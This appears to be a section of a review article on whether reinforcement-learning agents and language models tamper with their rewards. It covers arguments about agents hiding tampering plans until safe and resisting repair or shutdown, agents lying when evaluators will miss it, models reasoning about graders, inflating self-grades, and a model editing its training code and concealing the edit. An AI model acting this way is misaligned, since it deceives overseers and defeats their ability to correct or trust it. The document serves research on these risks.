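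The agent would not necessarily avoid using energy. Cohen points out that people think of spending energy as bad, but it is unclear how to build that attitude into an agent that only maximises reward. If taking more energy had no downside, even a tiny gain would justify it. Still, the argument better supports the conclusion that the agent would remove people's ability to switch it off, which could be its largest remaining risk, than the conclusion that it would use every joule on Earth. Losing that ability could be catastrophic for people even if the agent then stopped expanding.

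### Behaving well until tampering is safe

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to an agent that had no opportunity to tamper during training. It compares the agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once the bear is grown and understands its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hand. Similarly, an AI system that understands how reinforcement learning works might conclude that all its past successes came with a high number in a particular memory location. It could then expect to do perfectly at every future task by writing that number itself.

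Bengio and colleagues classify reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. They also argue that tampering is the only correct way for a reward-maximising agent to generalise. It can happen even if the agent receives no reward after training, because the agent still acts on the rewards its training led it to expect.

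An agent that plans to tamper has a reason to hide the plan until tampering is safe. In a hypothetical example, honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step. Tampering earns 1 per step, but for the first 50 steps it carries a 10% chance per step that people catch the agent and shut it down. After that, it is safe. With a discount factor of 0.99, tampering from the start is worth about 9, working honestly forever is worth 60, and working honestly for 50 steps before tampering is worth about 84. The agent therefore behaves exactly like an honest one for the first 50 steps.

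This agent would lose from a shutdown even if it never intended to tamper, so the prospect of tampering isn't its only reason to avoid one. But repairing the flaw would lose the waiting agent about 24 and an honest agent nothing, so the waiting agent has a reason to conceal the flaw and resist the repair. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prospect of tampering adds only about 0.02 to a total of 6, and the agent would sacrifice almost nothing for it. Like the argument about resources, this one applies only to an agent that cares about the distant future.

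Bengio and colleagues assume that a trained agent goes on trying to maximise the reward it anticipates. Turner's objection concerns that assumption.

### Reward as an update

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. If its task is to eat pizza, for example, it would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner doesn't expect highly capable trained agents to be reward optimizers by default, because reward changes the agent during training but isn't necessarily something the agent represents or seeks.

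The mathematics of a simple training algorithm shows why. REINFORCE is a policy gradient method, which means that it adjusts the network's weights directly to make rewarded actions more probable. The average direction of the adjustment is

∇J = E[Σ ∇ log π(*a*|*s*) · R].

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and R is the total reward for an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. The sum runs over the actions the agent took in that episode, and E averages over episodes. Each ∇ log π(*a*|*s*) is the change in the weights that would make that action more probable, and R determines the size of that change. Reward therefore strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour. The formula doesn't require the network to have a goal of getting reward.

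The car with the faulty GPS receiver can illustrate this. Suppose driving earns an average reward of 0.95 and exploiting the fault earns 1. If *p* is the car's probability of using the exploit, and a single weight determines *p* in the standard way, the expected adjustment towards the exploit is

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 0.95).

At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.0125, but at *p* = 0.000001 it is about 0.00000005. In 10,000 episodes, the second car has only a 1% chance of ever trying the exploit. If it never does, none of its updates depend on how much reward the exploit gives. Meanwhile, training keeps reinforcing the computations that recognise roads and steer to the station. By the time the car can understand how it could exploit a GPS fault, it may already want to reach stations and not care about the reading.

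The car could still come to value the exploit. A neural network uses many of the same weights in different situations, so an update that improves its driving also changes how it behaves in situations it has never encountered. Turner's argument shows that training need not produce a reward optimizer, but the update rule alone doesn't rule one out. The result depends on which computations the network was using when it received its rewards. If it earned them by checking the GPS reading and doing whatever made the GPS show "station", training would have reinforced a concern for the reading.

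In September 2023, Turner added a note saying that the essay addresses the "model-free policy gradient setting", including REINFORCE and PPO. Model-free agents learn which actions to take without learning a separate model that predicts the results. PPO is a widely used method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

### Agents that plan

A model-based agent can discover the exploit without trying it, because it learns to predict the outcomes and rewards of its actions and uses those predictions to compare plans. A low chance of stumbling on the exploit is therefore no longer a safeguard. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, search through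 possible moves using a learned value function, which estimates how well a position will turn out.

However, a planning agent maximises its *prediction* of value, which comes from past data. A car's value function might have learned that being at the station is good, or that the reading "station" is good. Training data from a working receiver fit both, as in Cohen's example with the box and the camera. Planning solves the exploration problem, but whether the planner chooses to tamper still depends on how its value function generalises, which is the subject of Cohen's third assumption. If the agent keeps learning from its rewards, a single successful use of the exploit could teach it to value the reading.

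In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen replies to Turner that part of the dispute is about words. Cohen would say a chess program believes that reward comes from winning, while someone else would say it just wants to win. He considers the two descriptions equivalent but prefers his own because it makes clear that the program needs a very strong bias towards one explanation of its rewards. He doubts that such a bias is compatible with great ability across many tasks. An agent that constantly faces new tasks has to treat some observation as information about what it should do, and it can interfere with that observation. For a chatbot, the observation might be the user's words "perfect, that's great", which the chatbot could obtain by controlling the microphone.

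This is a good argument that a versatile agent needs information about its goals, but it doesn't show that the agent values the information itself. A delivery driver learns each day's destination from a screen but doesn't want to change what the screen shows, because that would mean delivering to the wrong address. Whether an AI system treats such information as the driver does, or as the thing to maximise, again depends on how it generalises.

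*Two notions of a goal* draws a related distinction between learning from feedback and acting to reach a goal. People do both at once throughout life, but an agent whose training has ended only acts. Such an agent might pursue stations for as long as it operates, and no reward would correct or reinforce that aim. An agent that keeps learning could change its aims after tampering, even if it first tampered by accident.

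The interview also covers evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, although few people consciously pursue that. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and has not finished, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm can discard unsuccessful policies quickly. The algorithm can also use a learned model of the world to train a policy on situations that have never occurred. Evolution has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, but an algorithm with a model of sperm banks could adapt a policy to them in advance. A designer could also use imagined situations to train an agent *not* to tamper, so this ability doesn't by itself favour either outcome.

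Some critics of Turner cite reward hacking by language models as proof that these models optimise reward. Turner's account explains the same behaviour without that assumption, because if a shortcut earned reward during training, training made the shortcut more probable. A model that repeats a familiar shortcut may have learned only a habit. If a model worked out an unfamiliar way to obtain reward and preferred it to doing the task, that would be stronger evidence that it optimises reward.

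### Agents that know how they are trained

Turner's exploration argument is also weaker for language models, because they are trained on text about reward, evaluation and tampering before reinforcement learning begins. A model can therefore reason in its first episode about what a grader will reward. *Demand characteristics* compares this with a problem in psychology, where participants guess the purpose of an experiment and change their behaviour to suit it. If reasoning about what training rewards produces higher-scoring answers, reinforcement learning will strengthen that reasoning.

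This threat model uses Turner's own mechanism, in which reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Here one of those computations is working out what the grader rewards. An accurate training signal doesn't prevent this reinforcement, since predicting a perfect grader also improves a model's score.

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI that learns the way the brain does, gave a different reason to expect trouble. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an AI's visible actions and their effects, not on what the AI is thinking. Nearly all reward functions in the technical literature are behaviorist, including those that score a language model's text. Under such a function, punishing an AI for lying is the same as punishing it for getting caught.

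Suppose an agent sometimes fails at its task. It gets a reward of 0.2 for admitting failure, 1 for falsely claiming success if evaluators miss the lie, and 0 if they catch it. Evaluators catch 90% of false claims. An agent that always admits its failures averages 0.2, and one that always lies averages 0.1. An agent that can tell when evaluators will miss a lie, and lies only then, averages 0.28. Training can therefore punish most lies and still favour an agent that has learned to avoid detection.

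Byrnes expects the agent's motivation to shift towards "follow the rules unless I can get away with it", because the reward function reinforces that rule more consistently than "follow the rules". He thinks a preference for simple rules won't prevent this, since learning systems already handle exceptions well. For example, a game-playing program can learn that touching the ghosts in *Pac-Man* is bad except when they turn blue. He also doesn't expect traps to remove the motivation. A prisoner who has been caught escaping several times learns which escapes fail but still wants to leave.

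Byrnes's agent need not value reward for its own sake. It might want to win video games or write good papers, and a copy of itself on the internet could help with either aim by acquiring money and computers. If the agent did want to wirehead, the copy could blackmail laboratory staff into setting its reward to the maximum. The argument supports Bengio and colleagues' concern about deception even if their account of what the agent values is wrong.

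Byrnes concedes that the argument isn't conclusive, because training doesn't usually find the best possible policy. One critic replies that evaluators don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically. In the numerical example, an agent that couldn't tell which lies would succeed would do better to be honest. The critic also argues that training should reinforce secret power-seeking only if it pays off within the period over which people assign rewards, which is currently short. Byrnes answers that a child can pursue a 30-year career plan without having lived for 30 years. His argument is mainly about a kind of planning agent that nobody has built yet, and he extends it to language models only if they get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning.

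### Reasoning about the grader

There is now direct evidence that language models think about what earns reward. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as representing a grader and adjusting behaviour to what the model believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in deployment. OpenAI reports that checkpoints (versions saved during training) of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting.

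OpenAI considers reasoning about graders evidence of reward-seeking but a poor way to measure it, since a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. A model might also write about graders for reasons other than seeking reward. Its training text contains many accounts of students trying to work out what an examiner wants, and some of the reasoning models produce has no effect on their answers.

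*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* compares hints about reward with direct instructions. During reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities, a model increasingly favoured the hints over the instructions. It had also begun to mention more often that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. It often identified such tests correctly, reasoned at length and still chose the misaligned action, which weakened the initial impression that it was trying to find out whether it was being watched. In almost all environments, its reasoning seemed to concern the grader or the reward.

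This is difficult to explain if reinforcement learning only makes models better at following instructions. But it doesn't show that the model values reward, because the model may have taken the hints as better evidence of what people really wanted. A contributor to the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* concludes that nobody can yet tell what kind of motivation it is. A model may want reward for its own sake, or it may want a high score so that developers won't modify it and it can pursue some other goal later. It would think about reward equally often in either case.

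Reward-seeking in OpenAI's sense is also weaker than what Cohen and his co-authors describe, because a model can try to produce what its grader likes without trying to alter the reward itself. A language model doesn't usually observe its reward, which the training program uses to change the model's weights. A model might also care only about reward in its current episode. It would then have little reason to secure resources for the distant future, and much of the argument about harm would not apply.

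### Observations that would separate the two views

A model pursuing the intended objective and a model pursuing the grader's judgement behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trains a model on synthetic documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that those beliefs conflict with the intended behaviour. For example, if documents convinced a model that its grader preferred long answers while its users still asked for short ones, a reward-seeker would give longer answers.

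Other tests follow from the arguments themselves:

| Situation | Expected of an agent that values its reward signal | Expected on Turner's account |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can have the reward without the task, or the task without the reward | It takes the reward | It does the task |
| A model-free agent that never tampered in training gets an easy opportunity | It tampers once it understands the opportunity | It carries on with the task |
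| The agent learns that its reward signal no longer tracks the task | It follows the signal | It continues with the task as before |

A commenter on Turner's essay proposed a test with simulated agents. In a grid world, an agent does a simple task near its starting point, while a distant set of buttons determines the reward. In 99% of episodes the button settings match the agent's success at the task, and in the rest they are random. If changing the buttons carelessly usually brings a very bad reward, the commenter expects an ordinary policy gradient agent to learn the task and leave the buttons alone. The commenter also expects a sizeable fraction of model-based agents to learn to use the buttons, and agents designed for thorough exploration to do so more often. Turner replied that he would predict roughly the same. On this test, at least, he and the commenter disagree more about which kind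 of agent future AI will resemble than about how each kind would behave.

An agent that declines to tamper is evidence for Turner's account only if it isn't waiting for a safer opportunity. The tests are therefore most informative with agents that are too weak to plan that far ahead or that believe nobody will detect or punish tampering. To find out why a model seeks reward, researchers could convince it that no one will ever retrain it or use its score. A model that sought high scores only to protect another goal would then have no reason to seek them, while one that valued the score itself would continue.

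## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents that can alter their inputs

The most direct way to test whether a trained agent will fake its observations is to give it an action that does so, then compare what it observes with what is true. Researchers can measure both exactly in a small simulated world. An agent may tamper and neglect its task because tampering earns the most reward, in which case a better learning algorithm would produce tampering more reliably. It may also tamper because the algorithm got stuck before learning to do the task, even though the task earns more.

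### The tomato garden

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid worlds that each test for one kind of unsafe behaviour. In one, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent's reward depends on how many plants look watered. When the agent stands on a certain square, it wears a bucket over its head that makes every plant look watered, although the plants themselves have not changed. A separate score, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that are actually watered.

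In this garden, Leike and colleagues trained A2C, a policy gradient method, and Rainbow, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. They trained each algorithm 20 times for a million steps, using a different random seed each time, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to earn a high observed reward by using the bucket, but did badly on the hidden score.

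Staying in the bucket is tampering because it is optimal. The agent receives the maximum observed reward at every step, so watering can't earn it more. It loses nothing by going blind, because nothing in the garden can harm it. The bucket was also easy to find, because the grid was at most ten squares wide and Rainbow began by moving entirely at random, then reduced its random moves gradually over 900,000 steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an agent would seek out a bucket it had never tried, which was what Turner and his critics disagreed about.

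Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test may seem unfair. If the bucket were a switch for a sprinkler that watered every plant, the agent would see the same thing, and using it would be an excellent solution. They suggest that an agent could tell the two cases apart if it could learn about the reward of a state without being in that state. Later work on decoupled feedback develops this idea.

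Learning the reward function from people's preferences would not necessarily solve the problem, since a person who saw only the agent's view could be fooled too. It can also introduce new errors. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an agent in a tomato grid that learned its reward function from 1,800 comparisons between pairs of trajectories. In these comparisons, visiting more tomato squares was always better, so the learned function rewarded the agent for entering any tomato square, watered or not. The agent ended up staying on a single square, exploiting the flawed reward function without needing a bucket to alter its observations.

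### Language models in the garden

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted these grid worlds to text and tested four language models on them without further training. At each step, the model received the grid as a pattern of characters, the symbol for its own position, the four possible moves and a record of its last four steps. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The models' average scores in the tomato garden were as follows.

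| Model | Score for plants that looked watered | Score for plants that were watered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

GPT-5-mini's observed score was almost four times its real score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's observed and real scores matched in every seed, so it apparently never used the bucket. It also watered the most plants.

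Çağatan and Zhao consider the large gaps consistent with the models exploiting their observations. But the prompts mentioned neither the goal nor the reward, to avoid reminding the models of a published test. A model could not see that the bucket gave reward, and might have walked into it only because it was an unusual symbol. Something similar happened in another grid, where a model should not avoid a square that may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well there because it mistook the square for an item to collect. After the square shut it down, it concluded that it must have picked the item up.

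Çağatan and Zhao tested whether missing instructions explained the failures by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct the goal of a different task, a boat race. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without instructions, so they conclude that the lack of instructions was not the main problem. They made no such comparison for the tomato garden, where the scores show that models can end up in the bucket but not why.

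Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the tasks, though not on the tomato garden. With the training algorithm, GRPO, the model attempts an episode several times, and the attempts that earn more reward than the others are reinforced. In the boat race, the boat earns reward for entering arrow squares in the right direction, and can cheat by moving back and forth over one arrow. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters settled on this trick, with an observed score of about 22 and a hidden score near zero.

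Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models never tried a complete lap and so training had no laps to reinforce. A small bonus for varied behaviour had no effect, and one ten times larger made the models incoherent. But the reward gave the models little reason to change. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove real laps and received an observed score of only 24, barely more than the trick scored. Better exploration might therefore have found the laps without making the models prefer them by much.

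### The noisy television

Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker used the delusion box to make its observations easy to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, studied agents with the opposite aim. A neural network predicts what will follow each action, and the agent's reward is

*r* = −log *p*(φ(next observation) | current observation, action),

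where φ is a compressed description of the observation. The agent thus earns more when the prediction is worse. As the network learns, familiar places become predictable and stop paying, so the agent has a reason to look for new ones.

Burda and colleagues trained agents with PPO in 54 environments, mostly video games, and the agents often made progress without receiving any of the environments' own rewards. Some learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start, where they could already predict what would happen.

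The researchers then put a television in a 3D maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. According to Metoyer's summary, the television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal. The television is so attractive because its pictures remain surprising. If, for example, every press brought up one of 32 equally likely pictures, even a perfect predictor would be surprised by log₂ 32 = 5 bits per press forever, while the surprise from any corridor in the maze would eventually fall towards zero.

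The camera accurately shows what is on the television screen, so this is not strictly a case of input tampering. The fault lies in the reward function, which rewards noise. Burda and colleagues write that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making any progress.

Measuring prediction errors only on features of the scene that the agent can affect lets it ignore leaves blowing in the wind. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this fails with the television because the agent holds the remote control. An older proposal rewards the agent only for errors that shrink with time. Noise never becomes more predictable, so the agent stops getting reward from it, much as a knowledge seeker that values information gain does.

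### A reward the agent can reset

A curious agent can collect unlimited reward from the television. Metoyer tested whether an agent would still abandon its task if tampering could earn only a small, fixed amount. The test used the maze agents that earn reward when their total drive D falls and can reset their three needs to zero with one action. Unlike the bucket, the reset leaves the agent's view of the maze intact.

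In the DoorKey maze, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to unlock a door with a key and then pick up a ball. Finishing the task at step *t* of a maximum *T* earns a reward of 1 − 0.9*t*/*T*. Each need grows by a fixed amount per step, which was 1/160 or 1/40 in the runs with a reset action. Seeing a new view reduces the need to explore by 0.1, while picking something up or opening a door fully satisfies the corresponding need.

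The agents saw the 7-by-7 area in front of them and their own need levels. They chose from seven actions. The seventh normally does nothing, but Metoyer made it the reset action in some runs and left it useless in others with the same seeds. Each agent trained with PPO for two million steps on the sum of the task reward and the need-based reward. PPO usually rescales its estimates of how much better or worse each action was than expected, so that they have the same spread in every batch. Metoyer ran DoorKey with and without this rescaling, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes at the end of training.

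| Maze and growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Altogether, agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it. In all nine failures without it, the agent was farming: it kept dropping the key and picking it up again.

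Metoyer also trained agents on the task reward alone. With normalisation, these agents solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Agents that also received the need-based reward with slow growth solved it in all 20, but when they could reset their needs, they did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone. Without normalisation, agents trained on the task reward alone never solved DoorKey, so comparing other agents with them is uninformative.

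### The most that tampering can earn

The reward at each step is the drop in D, so over an episode of *T* steps the need-based rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{*T*−1} − D_*T*) = D₀ − D_*T*.

Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. D is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so the total is at most D₀, which is 0.75. With a discount factor γ, the total becomes

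D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(*T*−2) · D_{*T*−1}) − γ^(*T*−1) · D_*T*,

which again subtracts only amounts that are zero or positive.

This limit still applies when an agent presses the reset, because the reset only sets the next value of D to zero. Suppose an agent presses it and then wanders for ten steps while its needs grow by 1/40 per step. Each need reaches 0.25 and D reaches 3 · 0.25² = 0.1875, so the agent loses 0.1875 in reward. Pressing the reset again only recovers that 0.1875, so the agent gains no net reward.

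An agent that never finishes the task can therefore earn at most 0.75 in total, however often it presses the reset, while one that finishes can earn much more. The shortest solution to DoorKey takes a median of 17 steps. If an agent presses the reset once and then follows a route of that length, it gets 0.75 immediately and a task reward worth about 0.82 after discounting, minus a little for needs that grow on the way. Metoyer computed the returns of several kinds of solution on 200 sampled layouts of each maze. In every setting with a reset action, the best of these solutions had a return of at least 1.46 on every layout.

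The best solutions use the reset only once or twice. The first press collects the whole 0.75 immediately, whereas an agent that doesn't press it gets part of that reward only on reaching the key and the door. The press delays the task reward by one step, which reduces its value by only about 1%. A second press just before the goal is worthwhile if the needs have grown enough since the first to outweigh another step of delay. This was true on all 200 DoorKey layouts with fast growth, but on only 57 with slow growth. Further presses waste time. On a simplified grid where Metoyer could calculate the optimal policy exactly, tampering added just 0.012 to the return with slow growth and 0.048 with fast growth.

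These calculations assume an agent that can see the whole maze. The trained agents saw only part of it, which may make a solution worth more than 0.75 harder for them to find. But most of the agents without a reset action learned to solve the maze with the same limited view, and their policies would have worked just as well for agents that had the reset action and didn't use it. In the settings where every run solved DoorKey, agents earned 0.56 to 0.74 from their needs before discounting, plus a task reward of about 0.97 for a typical 20-step solution. The agents with a reset action could therefore have earned about twice as much as they did.

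### How the agents got stuck

The agents with a reset action behaved almost at random. In DoorKey, they got the key in 73–92% of episodes but unlocked the door in only 14–17%, and their episodes usually lasted almost until the time limit. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, their needs stayed close to zero, and they earned about 0.70 per episode after discounting, which is nearly the maximum possible without solving the maze.

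The trained agents pressed the reset on 6–10% of steps when their needs grew slowly and on 19–27% when their needs grew quickly. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on 14% of steps. Because the trained agents pressed it less often than chance when needs grew slowly, it would be misleading to say that they learned to prefer tampering to the task. Metoyer says more cautiously that PPO failed to learn the task and its policy stayed diffuse.

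Metoyer's explanation is that a nearly random agent already earns almost all the need-based reward it can. It would press the reset about 91 times in a full episode by chance, which keeps its needs low. The only large improvement left is reaching the goal, which a randomly moving agent seldom does. Each press brings an immediate reward, and these frequent small rewards may drown out the rare large one.

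The training records fit this explanation. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, and half did so within about 27,000 steps. But of the 77 that reached it and ultimately failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task before their success rate fell. Most had reached the goal by luck and never learned to repeat it. Metoyer did not test the explanation directly, for example by changing how strongly PPO encourages varied behaviour, which could matter a great deal for policies that stayed so close to random.

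### Charging for each press

Metoyer then subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward each time it pressed the reset in DoorKey, using slow growth and normalisation. Agents solved the maze in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, in 3 with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. At 0.1, seven of the agents still pressed the reset at least once per episode on average, but this no longer stopped them from solving the maze.

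A penalty of 0.1 was probably enough because it outweighed the reward available. At 0.01, the typical agent still pressed the reset about 27 times per episode, which lost it 0.27 and left its total positive. At 0.1, the same 27 presses would lose it 2.7, far more than the maximum of 0.75 it could gain from its needs, so wandering around and pressing occasionally becomes a clear net loss. Metoyer had expected agents to solve only 3 of 20 runs at this penalty, so the remedy worked much better than predicted. But a designer can penalise only tampering that the system can recognise, which here was a single labelled action.

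The difference between 2 and 71 solved runs out of 80 is far too large to be due to chance, but the study is a preprint by one author and covers only two mazes and essentially one configuration of PPO. Metoyer recorded predictions before each main round of experiments and, from the third round on, published a digital fingerprint of each prediction file. Readers can check that a file matches its fingerprint, but the dates of the predictions are self-reported. The results failed to support 9 of the 23 hypotheses, including the prediction that farming would also occur in KeyCorridor.

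Metoyer proved the 0.75 limit and made the comparison on 200 layouts only after the experiments had finished. This doesn't weaken the proof, which holds for any policy, but it matters somewhat more for the comparison, because Metoyer chose which kinds of solution to include after seeing the results. The program that detects events also missed door openings during the first episode in each of 16 parallel copies of the maze. The runs without a reset action had the same error, so it probably doesn't explain the difference, though Metoyer didn't repeat the training without the error.

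### Optimal tampering and failed learning

In both the tomato garden and DoorKey, agents kept their observed reward high while neglecting their task. A more capable learner would find the bucket sooner in the garden and stay there, but in DoorKey it would press the reset once or twice and then walk to the goal. As agents improve, tampering should therefore become more common where it is optimal and rarer where it results from failed learning.

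The two cases also call for different remedies. The tomato agent needs a different reward or a garden without a bucket, and training it for longer would make matters worse. The DoorKey agent's reward already favours the task, so that agent needs help with learning. One way to tell the cases apart without calculating the optimal policy would be to start training from an agent that already does the task. If tampering is optimal, an agent that has tried it should tend to shift towards it with further training. If the earlier agents were merely stuck, this one should carry on with the task. To reduce farming, Metoyer tried something similar and started agents in the room with the goal early in training. This made no difference, with 10 of 20 agents farming compared with 9 of 20 before, so early exposure to the better option does not always correct a failure of learning.

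The formal arguments about AIXI and Cohen's advanced agents concern optimal tampering. DoorKey is weak evidence for them because tampering was not optimal there. But the experiment reveals a gap in any safety analysis based only on incentives. Such an analysis would have predicted one or two harmless presses and a solved maze, but 78 of 80 runs failed.

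## Experiments with language models that can influence their own scores

In DoorKey, a small extra reward kept agents from learning a far more valuable task, and the same failure occurs in language models. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in several environments, including ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In ALFWorld, a model received a reward of 10 for completing its task and nothing for failing. At each step it also predicted a few features of its next observation, such as its location. It gained a little reward if this prediction was better than the previous one and lost a little if it was worse. These amounts form a telescoping sum, like Metoyer's need-based rewards, so predictions could add at most 0.1 to the reward for an episode.

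All eleven runs that kept this reward and GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed, not counting those in one synthetic environment, where training only stalled. By the end, the ALFWorld models predicted almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

The cause lies in how GRPO compares attempts at a task. It subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each attempt, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. When every attempt fails, the rewards differ mainly because of the predictions. Let *s* be an attempt's prediction score, *m* and σ the mean and standard deviation of these scores in the group, and λ the weight that the designer gives them. The normalised reward is then

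(λ*s* − λ*m*)/(λσ) = (*s* − *m*)/σ,

and the weight cancels out. Suppose four failed attempts have prediction scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With a weight of 0.1, the best attempt earns only 0.03 more than average, but normalisation turns this into about 1.3. With a weight of 0.01, the result is still about 1.3. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and in each case the model completed 1% of its tasks or fewer by the end. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, models did about as well as they did without the prediction reward.

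This is reward gaming, because the models' observations remained accurate and the reward function scored their predictions correctly. The models behaved like Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker, but completing the task would have earned them at least a hundred times as much reward as the predictions could. Their behavior is therefore a failure of learning, as in DoorKey. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint, though Wang registered the experiments in advance.

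### Grading its own work

A language model that grades itself can answer a question and inflate its grade in the same round, so it can tamper without giving up its task. Africa and Ting let two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, grade their own answers. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary.

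Africa and Ting trained the models for 500 rounds with REINFORCE under three conditions:

- The model did the task, and the external score was its reward.
- The model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the external score was still its reward.
- The model graded its own answer, and that grade was its reward.

On summarisation, the model's average grade for its own work exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when training ignored the grade. Both conditions used the same prompts, so the extra 0.37 comes from letting the grade set the reward, not from asking the model to grade itself.

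Higher grades probably don't account for all of that difference, because the gap also widens when accuracy falls. When Llama's own grade was its reward, REINFORCE strengthened whatever summary came before a high grade, and nothing in training favoured good summaries. Llama's accuracy was about 0.05, down from about 0.20 when it did the task without grading itself. The remaining gap of 0.55 may also overstate the models' overconfidence, since ROUGE gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words.

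On sentiment classification, the gap between a model's grade for itself and its accuracy was only about 0.20 when the grade set the reward. Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worse on ambiguous tasks because a model expects less reward from doing them honestly. But a grade can't exceed 1, so a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't have a gap above 0.20, even if it always gives itself full marks. Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic was 0.75 while it was inflating its grades, so its gap couldn't exceed 0.25. So the smaller gaps don't show that clear tasks discourage inflation.

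Inflating the grade is a form of input tampering, because the reward function uses the grade as a measure of the answer's quality and inflation makes that measure inaccurate. But it has little in common with faking a sensor. The model is prompted to give a grade, so it doesn't have to discover how its reward works or gain access to anything, and it loses no information by inflating the grade. We would expect high grades given Africa and Ting's lemma about manipulation and the way REINFORCE works. The result is weak evidence about whether a model would blind itself for a better score.

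Both models are small by current standards. Africa and Ting caution that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its training, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

### From flattery to editing the reward

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested whether a language model would tamper with its reward function after training only on milder forms of cheating. The model trained in a series of environments that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. In the earliest, it could earn reward by echoing a user's political views, which is reward gaming. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks appear complete, which is input tampering if the reward function used the checklist as its record of what the model had done.

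In the last environment, the model could tamper with its reward function by editing a version of its own training code to receive a much higher reward. Although the researchers never trained the model in this environment, it tampered in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 1 in 730), and in seven of those it also altered a file to hide what it had done. A control model trained only to be helpful made no attempt to tamper in 100,000 trials.

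The comparison with the control model is stronger than the small number of cases might suggest. If the trials were independent, the control model's zero cases in 100,000 trials mean that its true rate is very probably below 3 in 100,000. The other model's rate was about 137 in 100,000, so the series of environments seems to have raised the rate at least 40-fold.

Adding training that rewarded harmless and honest answers didn't significantly change the rate of tampering. Training the model not to flatter users reduced it substantially, but not to zero.

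The researchers made tampering easier to find than usual by telling the model that it was in training, giving it a private scratchpad for planning, and deliberately rewarding dishonesty in the earlier environments. Anthropic made no claim about how often the models then in public use would tamper in realistic situations. The experiment also does not show whether the model learned to value reward or only acquired a habit of altering whatever file determines its score.

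### How far cheating spreads

The 2024 environments were artificial. In late 2025, Anthropic studied cheating that develops in environments from its production training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from recent experiments that reward hacking is "highly generalizable". It argues that large models can reason about how people evaluate them, so their cheating is no longer just a collection of separate bugs.

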